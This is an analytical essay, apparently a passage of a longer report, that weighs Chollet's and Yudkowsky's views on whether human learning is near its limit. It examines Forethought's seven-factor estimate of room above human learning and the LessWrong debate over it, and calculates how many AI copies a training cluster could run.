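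The ratio comes from a definition that Chollet proposed in 2019 and that ARC Prize still uses. It defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the new situations are. For a single task, and leaving out the details, this is

intelligence = (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

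Generalisation difficulty is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the test differs from the practice. Someone who plays decent chess after 50 games is more intelligent by this measure than a program that needs a million games to play equally well. A developer can always increase a program's skill by adding data or built-in knowledge, but both also increase the denominator.

The ratio must have a maximum, because a learner cannot get more information out of its examples than they contain, but we can't infer from this how close people are to that maximum. Chollet concedes that even smart individuals are not quite there, though he has not measured the gap, and in 2019 he saw no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper limit. GPT-6 Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's games in fewer moves than most people, but only after a huge training run, which would count as experience under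 Chollet's formula.

How close a learner comes to the bound also depends on the range of problems. Yudkowsky gives a simple example in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, from December 2017. Someone has to predict the flips of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives

probability of heads = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives a 66.5% chance that the next flip is heads. We can score a predictor by how many bits it would take to record the flips using its predictions. Over 1,000 flips of a biased coin, Laplace's rule takes at most about 10 bits more than a predictor that knew the bias from the start, so it is nearly perfect for biased coins. But if the flips alternate between heads and tails, the rule keeps predicting about 50% and takes roughly 1,000 bits to record a pattern that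 a child would notice. Similarly, people could be close to the bound on the problems their ancestors faced and far from it on others.

Chollet's formula has no term for computation, so even if people learn from experience almost as well as possible, an AI system might learn the same things with far less computation than a brain uses.

### Doing well with little

The psychologist Thomas Griffiths gives a reason to expect human thinking to be efficient. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), he traces its main features to three limits. People have little time, since even a long life lasts less than a million hours. They have one brain with a fixed amount of computing power. And they cannot copy what they know into someone else's head.

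Each shortage favours a particular ability. People learn quickly from few examples because anyone who needed thousands to recognise a tiger would not have survived. They break large problems into smaller goals because they can't plan all the way to the end. They teach, talk and write because they have no more direct way to pass on what they have learned.

*Humans* (Griffiths, 2019) calls the general idea resource rationality. Under the classical theory of rational choice, an agent should take the action with the best expected result, however long it takes to work out. A resource-rational agent instead chooses the way of thinking that best balances the expected result against the time and effort the thinking takes. By this standard, some familiar human errors look like the result of sensible ways to save effort.

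One of these is the tendency to overestimate rare disasters. Suppose someone decides whether to play Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, by imagining a few possible outcomes. If they imagine each outcome as often as it really occurs, they need 38 tries for a 99.9% chance of including the fatal one. It is quicker to imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by how much they matter. If death matters 1,000 times as much as survival, they then imagine dying 99.5% of the time, so one or two tries are enough to make the right decision, even though they greatly overestimate the risk. Griffiths thinks that the fear of sharks and plane crashes may work the same way. When a listener raised people's taste for too much sugar and fat, he agreed that some human failings have other causes.

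He also cites the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who considered perhaps three moves a second while using about as much power as a light bulb. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat him in 1997, examined around 200 million positions a second. Kasparov still won one of the six games and drew three.

But a method can make good use of limited computing power and still fall far short of the best possible result. Mathematicians know that any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, yet Griffiths reports that the fastest human methods take around 50. Those methods fit in a short booklet, while the shortest solutions follow no simple pattern that a person could memorise. Fifty moves may therefore be close to ideal for a human brain, but a system with more computing power could find shorter solutions.

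### What larger brains cost

Evolution enlarged the human brain to about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, then stopped. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes the obstacles to further growth. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest, and 65% in a newborn. In most mammals, larger brains also have larger neurons that lie further apart, so signals take longer to arrive. Signals travel faster along a thicker axon, the fibre that carries them from a neuron, but doubling the axon's width doubles its energy use and raises signal speed by only about 40%.

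Making neurons smaller doesn't work either. Neurons send signals by opening tiny channels in their membranes, and heat opens some of these at random. A thick axon has so many channels that a few errors don't matter, but in an axon thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres, a single error can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons are already close to that size. Simon Laughlin, the neuroscientist who calculated this, thinks brains probably face diminishing returns rather than a hard limit like the speed of light.

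The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth compared the circuits for vision, smell and navigation in bees, octopuses, crows and mammals, and found the same basic arrangement in all of them. Scientific American suggests that evolution may therefore have reached a nearly optimal design. At most, this shows that evolution found the best arrangement of neurons, so it gives Chollet only limited support.

All these limits come from building a brain out of cells inside an animal. The animal's head has to fit through the birth canal and its energy has to come from food, but a data centre has neither restriction. Evolution also has to work by modifying existing parts. Yudkowsky points out that human engineers find wheels and steel very useful, but no animal has wheels or steel bones because no series of small, useful changes leads to them.

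One change in brain design lets primates fit far more neurons into a large brain than most mammals can. Primate neurons stay small as brains grow, while those of most mammals get larger. A rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to have as many neurons as a 1.4-kilogram human brain. The point at which larger brains stop being worthwhile therefore depends on their design, and there may be better designs that evolution never reached.

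Brains may also have a worse way of learning than artificial networks. When a language model makes an error, its training algorithm calculates how a small change to each of its billions of parameters would have affected that error. A synapse changes without such a calculation, responding only to activity in the two neurons it connects and to chemical signals, such as dopamine, that spread through the surrounding tissue. This limitation looks severe, and removing it could make learning much more efficient. But nobody knows how much it matters in practice, and brains still learn language from thousands of times fewer words than language models do.

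Yudkowsky infers from the growth of our ancestors' brains over millions of years that each addition was worth more than the one before, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving too. His reasoning is that extra brain tissue burdens the body, so it spreads through a population only if its advantages outweigh that burden. But the advantage that matters in evolution is having more surviving children, and a larger brain might have provided it mostly by helping to outwit rivals. Brains also stopped growing when the added burden matched the benefits for an ape that lived by hunting and gathering, which may have been well below the size at which further growth would stop improving thinking.

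### The first species to build a civilisation

A different argument starts from the timing of evolution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it well known in 2014, and Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?*, a personal blog post, gives a short version. Evolution took around 50 million years to get from rat-like animals to chimpanzees, but only about five million more to get from a chimpanzee's brain to ours, with minor changes in structure. Everything since farming began 12,000 years ago has happened too quickly for evolution to change the brain much.

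If intelligence was rising slowly, and a civilisation appears soon after a species becomes clever enough to start one, then the first species to start one will be only just clever enough. If less intelligence had been enough, a less intelligent ancestor would have started a civilisation earlier. It would be a strange coincidence if the least intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the most that physics allows.

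The archaeological record fits this story poorly. People had brains about as large as ours some 300,000 years ago, so they may have been capable of farming for more than 280,000 years before they started. Populations in several parts of the world that had long been apart then took it up independently within a few thousand years of each other. A warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age explains this better than a sudden rise in intelligence.

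A weaker version of the argument still holds, because 300,000 years is only 6% of the time since our ancestors had brains like a chimpanzee's. Evolution had little time to go far past the threshold, whenever our ancestors crossed it. But if brains had already stopped growing by then, more time might have made no difference. The argument also gives no estimate of how far the maximum lies above the minimum. It makes it unlikely that people are exactly at the limit, but Chollet doesn't claim they are, and it is little help in judging whether they are close.

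### Differences between people

Human brains are very similar, yet people differ greatly in what they achieve. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least. If small differences between brains lead to such large differences in results, a brain somewhat better than the best human one might achieve far more.

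AI Impacts gives a good reason not to infer from differences in human ability that a better brain design is possible. Every generation inherits new mutations, most of those that have any effect are harmful, and natural selection takes time to remove them. People would therefore vary in ability even if the human brain were impossible to improve. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part would make it better. Variation from harmful mutations shows only how far people can fall below the best version of their existing design.

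If everyone carries some slightly harmful mutations that affect the brain, a person with none would probably think better than anyone alive, though nobody knows how much better.

Large differences in output also don't require large differences in thinking. Shockley's explanation was that publishing a paper takes several abilities, such as choosing a good problem, recognising a result and writing it up, and that their effects multiply. Someone a third better at each of eight such abilities would produce about ten times as much (1.33^8 ≈ 9.8). This weakens the evidence that some people are vastly better thinkers than others. But it also counts against Chollet's view that improvements near the bound are marginal, since several small gains in efficiency could together produce a large gain in results.

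In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet used differences between people to argue the other way. He wrote that if the brain were what mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky replied that even Einstein did not have a brain 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's.

Einstein also could not have had a complex mental ability that others completely lacked. If an ability depends on ten genes, and half the population has each of them, only one person in 1,024 will have all ten. That is too rare for natural selection to build the ability up piece by piece, so complex machinery in the brain has to be nearly universal. People are therefore variations on one design, and the best of them is a poor guide to what other designs could do. This argument seems right, and it applies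 equally to people who take the gap between an average person and a genius as evidence that much greater intelligence is possible.

### Arithmetic, memory and tools

People are bad at some kinds of thinking. Most can keep only about seven unrelated items in mind, and some researchers put the number nearer four. Most people also need paper to multiply large numbers. People can find close to the shortest route through a few dots on a map, but when psychologists asked for the longest route, people did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining dot.

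Chollet answers that people can use tools to get most of machines' advantages in speed, memory and recall. Someone with a calculator has no trouble with large numbers, and writing things down makes up for a poor memory. This is clearly right for storage and arithmetic.

But Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, objects that a notebook only stores information. A person who writes down 500 quantities can still think about how only a few of them relate at a time, so the notebook doesn't help with a pattern that appears only across all 500 together. His example is protein folding. A protein's shape depends on how hundreds or thousands of units pull on one another at once. Scientists with supercomputers tried for decades to predict these shapes before AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, largely succeeded.

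Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, makes a similar point about groups. Scientists who work together have to put their ideas into words, so they can share only the patterns they can notice and explain. Linguists spent decades looking for the rules of human language with little success, and then language models learned to use it fluently even though no one could write the rules down. Smith suspects that parts of physics and the social sciences may also follow patterns too diffuse for any person to grasp.

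A defender of Chollet could argue that AlphaFold is a tool like any other, since people built it and trained it on well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out. But if every AI system counts as a tool, then people with tools can match any machine by definition, and the claim is no longer about the human mind. AlphaFold and language models do show that machines can find patterns that people miss. But they needed far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime, so they don't show that machines use each example better.

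### Chess and Go

Games provide the clearest measurements of how far above people a machine can go. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a player whose opponent is rated d points higher can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, with a draw worth half a point. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The strongest programs, such as Stockfish, stand at around 3,600 on lists of computer ratings. These ratings come from games between programs, so the two scales may not match exactly. Taken at face value, a gap of about 700 points means that the best human player in history would score less than two points in 100 games.

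AI Impacts puts a beginner at chess at an Elo rating of about 800 and a world champion at about 2,800. Chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1,300 to 2,800, and have gained about 800 points since. On this scale, the best people are well below the best programs, but that gap is less than half the gap between a beginner and a champion.

The best chess programs may be close to perfect play. They usually draw when they play each other from the normal starting position, and most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Computers have worked out perfect play for every ending with seven pieces or fewer. Some of these endings take more than 500 moves to win, far more than any person could plan.

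In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone. It played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, and overtook the then-current version of the chess engine Stockfish after about four. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had learned Go in the same way. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Professional players later adopted some of the moves these systems favoured, including early corner invasions in Go that experts had long considered mistakes. Human players had evidently missed good ideas over centuries of study, even though they were able to use them.

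Someone who played ten games of chess a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. AlphaZero trained on around 240 times as many. Chollet's definition of intelligence divides by the amount of experience used, so it rates AlphaZero as a poor learner, but AlphaZero became far better at chess than any person.

Chollet considers board games a bad guide to general intelligence. He told The Verge (2019) that a project that sets out to play chess produces a system that plays chess and nothing else. We take skill at chess as a sign of intelligence because a person who is good at it must have learned it using general abilities, but a machine can acquire the skill without those abilities.

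Games also have features that most problems lack. A programmer can specify the rules exactly, so a computer can play millions of practice games without real-world trials, and every game ends with a clear result. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) finds the same pattern in AI's other successes. Coding, mathematics and weather forecasting all offer plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right and wrong answers. A cancer treatment, by contrast, can take years to test, and the results are often hard to interpret.

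Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between Go and general reasoning. If a system could surpass all human knowledge of Go by itself, he wrote, another might do the same for the methods of science. Later results partly support this view. Mathematics has no fixed list of legal moves, yet AI systems have saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 and improved on decades-old results in matrix multiplication. But a computer can often check a proof, much as it can check who won a game. AI's advantage therefore extends beyond games, though so far mainly to problems where a system can quickly find out whether it was right.

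### Efficient learners and capable ones

Yudkowsky tests arguments that intelligence stops near the human level mainly by applying them to chimpanzees. Chollet wrote in 2017 that intelligence depends on its environment, that larger brains are harder to coordinate, and that a mind is only one part of a larger system. All of this was true of chimpanzees too, yet humans, a much more capable relative, still evolved, so we can't use general arguments of this kind to determine where the limit is.

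A species that had reached the limit could look back at its less intelligent ancestors and reason in the same way. So the comparison with chimpanzees defeats several of Chollet's arguments but gives no evidence that humans are far from the limit.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples supports Chollet's view. Yudkowsky wrote that someone from 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not tell that it would cool a house, because nobody then understood how pressure affects temperature. He uses this to show how a more intelligent mind could find solutions that we would not recognise. But people in 1517 had the same brains as we do, and the whole difference came from five centuries of accumulated knowledge and better tools, which is where Chollet thinks most of our intelligence lies.

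Much of the disagreement arises because Chollet and Yudkowsky are discussing different quantities. Chollet's bound applies to how much skill a mind gets from a given amount of experience, while Yudkowsky is asking how much a mind can achieve in total, with any amount of experience, speed and hardware. AlphaZero did badly on the first measure and extremely well on the second, so both men could cite it. Yudkowsky also wrote that a bound is no comfort by itself, since something can be finite and still extreme, like the heat of a supernova.

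Training efficiency determines the ceiling on AI software, and neither quantity measures it. Chollet's ratio leaves out computation, and a machine could far surpass people in Yudkowsky's sense by using so much computation that its success would be no evidence of whether better algorithms are possible.

Chollet and Yudkowsky do disagree about tools, however. Chollet thinks that people with computers and colleagues can get most of the advantages of a faster mind with a larger memory. Yudkowsky expects a mind with those abilities built in to do much better, because people exchange ideas so slowly. In 1999 Kasparov played a game over the internet against thousands of people, who voted on each move after discussing it in a forum with the help of four strong young players. Kasparov won, which MIRI cites as a sign of how badly human brains combine. But a public vote is a crude way to combine them,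 and a well-run research team would probably do better.

Chess has since provided a more direct test. In the mid-2000s, teams of people and computers could beat the best programs playing alone, and Kasparov took this as proof that human judgement still mattered. Programs have improved so much since then that a human partner now adds almost nothing, and a person using Stockfish can match its strength only by playing the moves it recommends.

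## An itemised estimate of the room above human learning

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree about how close people are to the best possible learner, but neither gives a figure for the distance. Davidson and Houlden give one in their 2025 Forethought paper on a software intelligence explosion, a period of accelerating progress in which AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips. They estimate that when AI can first do all the work of AI researchers, its software will still be 6 to 16 OOMs from the effective limit. The gap between AI and human learning accounts for 2 to 6 of these, and the other 4 to 10 lie above human learning. They reach the 4 to 10 figure by listing seven ways to improve on a human learner and guessing how much each would contribute.

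When Davidson and Houlden describe a learner as 10 OOMs better than a human, they mean that it would use the same 1e24 FLOP as a human upbringing and become as capable as a human-like learner would with 1e34. This is very hard to test, because nobody knows what a human-like learner could do with ten billion lifetimes' worth of computation. They don't claim that a learner could acquire an adult's abilities with 1e14 FLOP, which is hardly believable, since a brain performs that much computation in a tenth of a second on Carlsmith's middle estimate. They think there may be much less room for cutting computation, because nobody could train a human-level AI with only the computation that GPT-4 uses to produce one token.

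### The seven factors

| Possible improvement | Range | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000x | 1 to 5 |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10x | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300x | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| No biological constraints | 3 to 100x | 0.5 to 2 |
| The best of human variation | 3 to 10x | 0.5 to 1 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30x | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10x | 0.5 to 1 |
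| All seven multiplied | 7,290 to 9e13x | 3.9 to 14 |

The first three factors concern what a person learns from. A brain has about 1e14 synapses but takes in only about 1e9 data points in 30 years, if each second of life counts as one. A language model with 1e14 parameters would need far more data to make good use of them.

Much of what people take in has little to do with their work. An expert in machine learning has spent at most eight hours a day, averaged over a lifetime, learning things that help with AI research. An AI system could train on relevant material around the clock, which gives the lower figure of threefold. The upper figure of tenfold would correspond to an expert who averaged 2.4 hours a day. Both figures assume that the other hours taught nothing useful. That is doubtful, since a child stacking blocks is learning about objects and causes.

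The relevant material could also be better. People learn faster from an outstanding teacher than from an average textbook, and AI could prepare better lessons than any teacher, including demonstrations of work that no person could do. AlphaZero learned chess partly in this way, because by the end of its training its opponent was stronger than any human.

The other four factors concern the learner. The brain's signals are slow, its synapses respond only to nearby activity, and it cannot share weights. A Transformer applies the same parameters to every token, so what it learns from a word in one position helps it in all the others. A patch of visual cortex that has learned to detect an edge cannot copy its connections to the patch next to it. Forethought acknowledges two considerations that favour the brain. AI chips have constraints of their own, such as slow access to memory, and evolution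 could shape the brain's hardware and learning rules together, while AI that improves only its software must work with existing chips.

The factor for human variation is based on an imagined person who has all the best mutations at once, plus more changes of the same kind. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that doubling the computation in a human lifetime would add 30 IQ points. A gain of 100 points would then be equivalent to 3.3 doublings, or a factor of ten. But IQ scores are based on how people rank against one another. Only about one person in 75 billion would score 100 points above the average, so no test can measure what such a score means.

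The argument for room to improve on the human learning algorithm is that evolution searches blindly and leaves obvious faults in place. In a giraffe, for example, one nerve runs down the neck and back up to reach a spot close to where it started. The genome also limits the brain's learning algorithm to about a billion bits, while AI could write a much longer one and build some knowledge in directly.

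The last factor is coordination. Copies of an AI system could exchange their internal states instead of putting their thoughts into words. This could make a large team much more capable, but it isn't a gain in training efficiency, which is what the other six factors are supposed to measure.

### From 14 OOMs to 10

The lower ends multiply to 10 × 3^6, or 7,290, and the upper ends to 9e13. Forethought rounds these to 4 and 14 OOMs, then lowers the upper figure to 10 OOMs because 14 seems extremely high and some of the factors may overlap.

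The top of the range, 10 OOMs, is a judgement rather than a calculated result. The version of Forethought's paper first posted on the online forum LessWrong gave the product of the factors' upper ends as 12 OOMs. A reader added up the OOMs and got 14. Davidson corrected the total but left the top of the range at 10.

Some double counting seems likely. A carefully chosen set of lessons would also leave out irrelevant material, and the genes that make some people more intelligent may well do so by improving the brain's learning algorithm. The experiments on language models by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and Han suggest how large such overlaps can be. In both, the combined gain in OOMs was about 30% smaller than the sum of the separate gains. Taking 30% off 14 OOMs leaves 9.8, almost exactly the top of Forethought's range. The match is probably a coincidence. The same correction would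 lower the bottom of the range from 3.9 OOMs to 2.7, but Forethought left it at 4.

The ends of the range are also much less likely than the middle, because all seven factors would have to be low or high together. Suppose that they are independent and that each is log-uniform, meaning that every equal stretch of its range in OOMs is equally likely. The average of each factor is then the midpoint of its range in OOMs, and its variance is the width of the range squared, divided by 12. The following is arithmetic on Forethought's ranges, not a result from the paper:

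- The averages add up to 8.9 OOMs.
- The variances add up to 2.0, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 OOMs.
- The amount of data alone contributes two-thirds of the variance.

On these assumptions, the total has about a one in four chance of exceeding 10 OOMs and less than a one in ten chance of falling below 7, the middle of Forethought's range. Lowering the top to 10 therefore moves the centre of the estimate down by about two OOMs. That could be right if the factors overlap, but the seven ranges on their own imply a higher number. Independence is also a generous assumption, since one small group supplied all the guesses. If they were generally too cautious or too bold, all seven factors would be wrong in the same direction and the true uncertainty would be larger.

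Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs between AI and human learning gives the total of 6 to 16. Forethought treats every value in that range as equally likely, so its middle estimate is 11 OOMs. Without the cut, the seven factors would give a middle estimate of about 13 OOMs, and with a 30% overlap they would give about 10. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought counts each OOM as a year of AI progress at that pace.

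### Applying the Chinchilla rule to a brain

The amount of data matters most to the total and has the most explicit calculation behind it. Forethought applies Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law to the brain by treating synapses as parameters.

With the corrected constants, a model with 1e14 parameters has a size penalty of 482/(1e14)^0.348, or about 0.006. With 1e9 data points, its data penalty is 2,085/(1e9)^0.366, or about 1.06. Nearly all of the avoidable error therefore comes from too little data, and most of the parameters are wasted. The combination of size and data that reaches the same total penalty with the least compute is about 290 million parameters and 7 billion data points. By the rule of 6 × N × D, training such a model takes 1.2e19 FLOP, about 80,000 times less than the 1e24 FLOP of a human lifetime, which is a gain of 4.9 OOMs.

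Forethought got similar answers. It read the gain off a graph and got over 5 orders of magnitude. Tamay Besiroglu, whose team corrected the constants, wrote code to calculate it properly and got 4.5.

Taken literally, though, the result is absurd. It implies that a brain with 290 million synapses, fewer than a honeybee's roughly one billion, could match an educated adult if it had 220 years of experience. It also implies that 1.2e19 FLOP of training is enough. GPT-2 used about 150 times as much and could write a passable paragraph, but it was nowhere near an educated adult.

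The brain is far outside the range of models the formula was fitted to. Hoffmann and colleagues used models with up to about 16 billion parameters, and training the largest on their smallest amount of text would have given it about one token for every three parameters. The brain has 6,000 times as many synapses as that model had parameters and, by Forethought's count, only one data point for every 100,000 synapses. The formula also doesn't account for the brain replaying experiences during rest and sleep, which lets it learn more than once from the same data.

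The assumption that the brain learns from one data point per second matters even more. It is partly reasonable, because training 1e14 parameters on one data point takes 6e14 FLOP, so a brain that performs 1e15 FLOP per second could process only one or two per second. But the eyes send the brain far more information in a second than a token carries. If the brain learned from ten data points a second with the same total computation, the gain would fall to 2.9 OOMs. At 100 a second, it would be about sevenfold, which is below the bottom of Forethought's range. At 1,000 a second, the brain would already be about 12 times as efficient as the best model the formula allows.

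Forethought concedes that the best balance of size and data for a brain may be completely different from a Transformer's. Its remaining argument is that animals don't live long enough to learn for thousands of years, so evolution could give them more synapses but not much more experience. This is plausible, because people can learn a new language or profession at fifty, which suggests that their brains weren't full at thirty. The argument supports the idea that more experience would make a brain more capable, but it doesn't quantify the gain.

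A gain of 4.5 OOMs would also imply a surprisingly large gap between AI's learning algorithms and the brain's. Today's language models already train on plenty of data for their size, so they don't have the fault that Forethought finds in the brain. If they are still four OOMs less efficient than people, their algorithms must be about 8.5 OOMs worse than the brain's would be with the right balance of size and data. That is possible, but it is a far stronger claim than the usual one that AI learns less efficiently than people.

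The other six factors multiply to between 729 and 900 million. On the same assumptions of independence and log-uniform ranges, their product centres on about 6 OOMs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 OOMs. Most of the upper half of Forethought's range of 4 to 10 OOMs depends on the brain being undertrained, but the rest of the range doesn't.

### The dispute about the range

A LessWrong commenter on the paper objected that the model was "far more detailed than its inputs are known". The commenter asked why a better learning algorithm should give a gain of 3 to 30 times, rather than 300 or 3 million, and why better data should give at most 300 times, rather than 3,000. Known physical limits, such as Landauer's, hardly constrain these numbers. The commenter had read the paper carefully twice without finding an argument for the range of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, and worried that a 40-page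 paper with a simulation would lead casual readers to think it contained much stronger evidence than it did.

Davidson conceded that the factor for a better algorithm essentially stands for all other possible improvements and is "especially ungrounded". He had added it after a reviewer pointed out that there could be further fundamental improvements, because leaving it out would have made the estimate too low. He had interviewed people about ways to improve on the brain, asked them to guess the size of the gains, and had others review the answers. He agreed that he had probably underestimated the uncertainty, and thought someone could substantially improve the estimate with a week of research and interviews. He noted that Lukas Finnveden had also argued for a wider range.

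But he rejected the charge that the paper had no evidence about how large an intelligence explosion could be, and listed five kinds:

1. The returns to software research may already be too low for progress to accelerate. In that case progress would slow down early, wherever the limit was.
2. Ten years of progress would take about 10 OOMs of efficiency gains. That is more than AI software has ever achieved, more than many technologies have achieved in their whole history, and about as much as computing hardware has. Returns could easily fall too low along the way.
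3. The paper estimates the gap between AI and human learning, and a much larger or smaller gap would have changed the forecast.
4. For some of the factors above human learning, readers can see roughly where the numbers come from. He named the undertrained brain, the small share of relevant data and the variation between people.
5. The remaining factors are guesses by people with relevant expertise. They could have failed to think of any large improvement on the brain, but they thought of several.

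The first two points concern how far progress would go before it slowed, and the third concerns a different gap. All three are reasonable replies to doubts about the forecast as a whole, but they don't support the range of 4 to 10 OOMs. Only the fourth and fifth points bear on that range. The most important example in the fourth is the undertrained brain, and the calculation for it gives absurd results when taken literally. The fifth is good evidence that the brain has several weaknesses, but experts who can name a weakness don't necessarily know how much removing it would help. The commenter was therefore largely right about the range.

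The same objection applies to the lower end, which the commenter didn't question. The paper doesn't show that every factor gives at least a threefold gain. Children may need most of their supposedly irrelevant experience, and a brain without biological constraints might learn only slightly better. If more data gave no gain and the other six factors each gave a twofold gain, the total would be 64-fold, or less than two OOMs.

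Forethought also cites past progress as a reason to doubt that another 10 OOMs are available. Epoch AI had found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by about two OOMs in three years, and Forethought reports no gain much larger than that over any period. Even the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimate for 2012 to 2023 is only 4.3 OOMs. A reader replied that these studies measure how much less computation is needed for a fixed level of ability, while the paper's limit concerns how much more ability is possible with fixed computation. Davidson agreed that this weakened the case against a high upper bound. The same reader noted that the cost of transistors fell by about eight OOMs between 1969 and 2005, but admitted picking a favourable example. Davidson answered that transistors had started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, so most of that progress was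 not progress beyond the brain.

Other commenters doubted that anyone could make such an estimate. One wrote that the number of OOMs determines whether AI ends up as slightly better software or as something close to a god. This commenter thought the reasoning behind any estimate would be almost circular, because any figure assumes answers to open questions about intelligence and computation.

After the exchange, Davidson removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper as showing exactly how big an intelligence explosion might be. He also added three caveats, which now appear in Forethought's version:

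- The results depend significantly on "guesswork and subjective judgement".
- The distance to the limit remains a "massive" uncertainty.
- Some factors could plausibly be larger than their upper estimates, especially the physical constraints and the improvements to the learning algorithm.

The third caveat fits poorly with the decision to lower the top of the range from 14 OOMs to 10. Davidson did test a top six OOMs higher. This hardly changed the estimated chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one, but raised the chance of fitting ten years into one by about ten percentage points.

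### Forethought's figure of 12 OOMs

The Forethought note on physical limits, which is labelled a rough research note, estimates about 12 OOMs of room for better software. It adds a gap of 5 OOMs between a hypothetical GPT-6 and human learning to Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 4 to 10 OOMs above human learning, then takes the middle of the resulting range of 9 to 15. The note appeared in March 2025, five months before the final version of Davidson and Houlden's paper.

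The two totals therefore agree because they share their most uncertain part, the seven factors, and any error in those factors would change both totals by the same amount. The note's middle estimate is 12 OOMs and the paper's is 11, only because the note assumes a gap of 5 OOMs between AI and humans, while the paper assumes 2 to 6, with a midpoint of 4. With the original top of 14 OOMs, the note's range would have been 9 to 19 and its middle estimate 14. The note adds that gains outside training efficiency, such as running finished models more efficiently, would probably raise its figure somewhat.

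Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* discusses a practical difficulty with the data factors, which account for up to 8.5 of the 14 OOMs. When a new kind of AI system replaces an old one, AI at first has no examples from which to learn how to work on it. The post argues that such shortages would slow the early stages of an AI-driven acceleration but not stop it. If so, a lack of data would delay software's use of the room above human learning, and the estimate of that room would still rest on the seven guesses.

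## What AI gains from copying, speed and more training

Forethought's seven factors are mostly ways software could learn better than a person. Digital minds would have other advantages, such as speed and numbers, because they run on computers, even if their algorithms were no better than the brain's. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished minds that are better than ours from minds that only think faster, and from large groups of minds that achieve more together than any member could alone.

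### One training run, many workers

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) compares the cost of a new human worker with that of a new digital one. Raising a child in the United States cost $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, and people usually take two or three decades to become productive workers. Copying a digital mind takes very little time and costs nothing beyond the hardware to run it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom) lists this quick, exact copying among the most basic features of software. The researcher Carl Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that anyone with an AI worker can run two copies by doubling their computers, and the copies can do different jobs.

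Training takes so much computation that the chips used for it can run many copies of the model afterwards. If a company trains a model with 5e26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, over 100 days, its chips perform about 6e19 FLOP per second. Generating a token then takes about 2 FLOP for every active parameter, meaning each parameter used to process that token. With 2e11 active parameters and a speed of 50 tokens a second, one copy needs about 2e13 FLOP per second. In theory, the same chips could run about 3 million copies.

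Memory makes the real number much lower. To write a token, the chips have to read all the active parameters from memory. At one byte each, these take up 200 gigabytes. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes and can read about 3.35 terabytes a second. Eight H100s together could read the parameters about 134 times a second, so a single copy could write at most about 134 tokens a second, using less than 1% of the chips' capacity for arithmetic.

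Companies therefore run copies in batches. The chips read the parameters once and use them to produce the next token for every copy in the batch. But each copy needs its own record of what it has read and written so far. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, this record takes up about 33 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. After storing the parameters, the eight chips have room for 13 records. Reading the parameters and all 13 records takes about 23 milliseconds, so each copy can write about 43 tokens a second.

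If the chips ran at 40% of their capacity during training, the company would need about 145,000 H100s to train the model in 100 days. In groups of eight, those chips could run about 240,000 copies with long records, one-twelfth of the theoretical number. DeepSeek-V3's design shrinks the record to about a fifth of that size, which would allow more than a million copies. Uneven demand, delays between chips and, in mixture-of-experts models, the memory taken up by inactive parameters would lower the number again, among other things.

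A training run of 5e26 FLOP uses as much computation as 500 human upbringings, on Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain. Divided among even 240,000 copies, that is about 1/500 of an upbringing each. If each copy could do one person's job, the company would have used far less computation per worker than human learning does, even though its training method was much less efficient.

*What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay by Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, takes this further. Patel argues that when the cost is spread over thousands of copies, a company can afford to give a model the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field. It can also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Patel says he is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

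### How fast one copy can think

People read about 240 words a minute and speak about 150, or roughly five and three tokens a second. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a model normally writes about 100 tokens a second in a single conversation. That is 30 times as fast as a person speaks. Models read faster than they write, and Greenblatt thinks that with enough computing power, one could read a million tokens in a minute or less, which would take a person about 52 hours.

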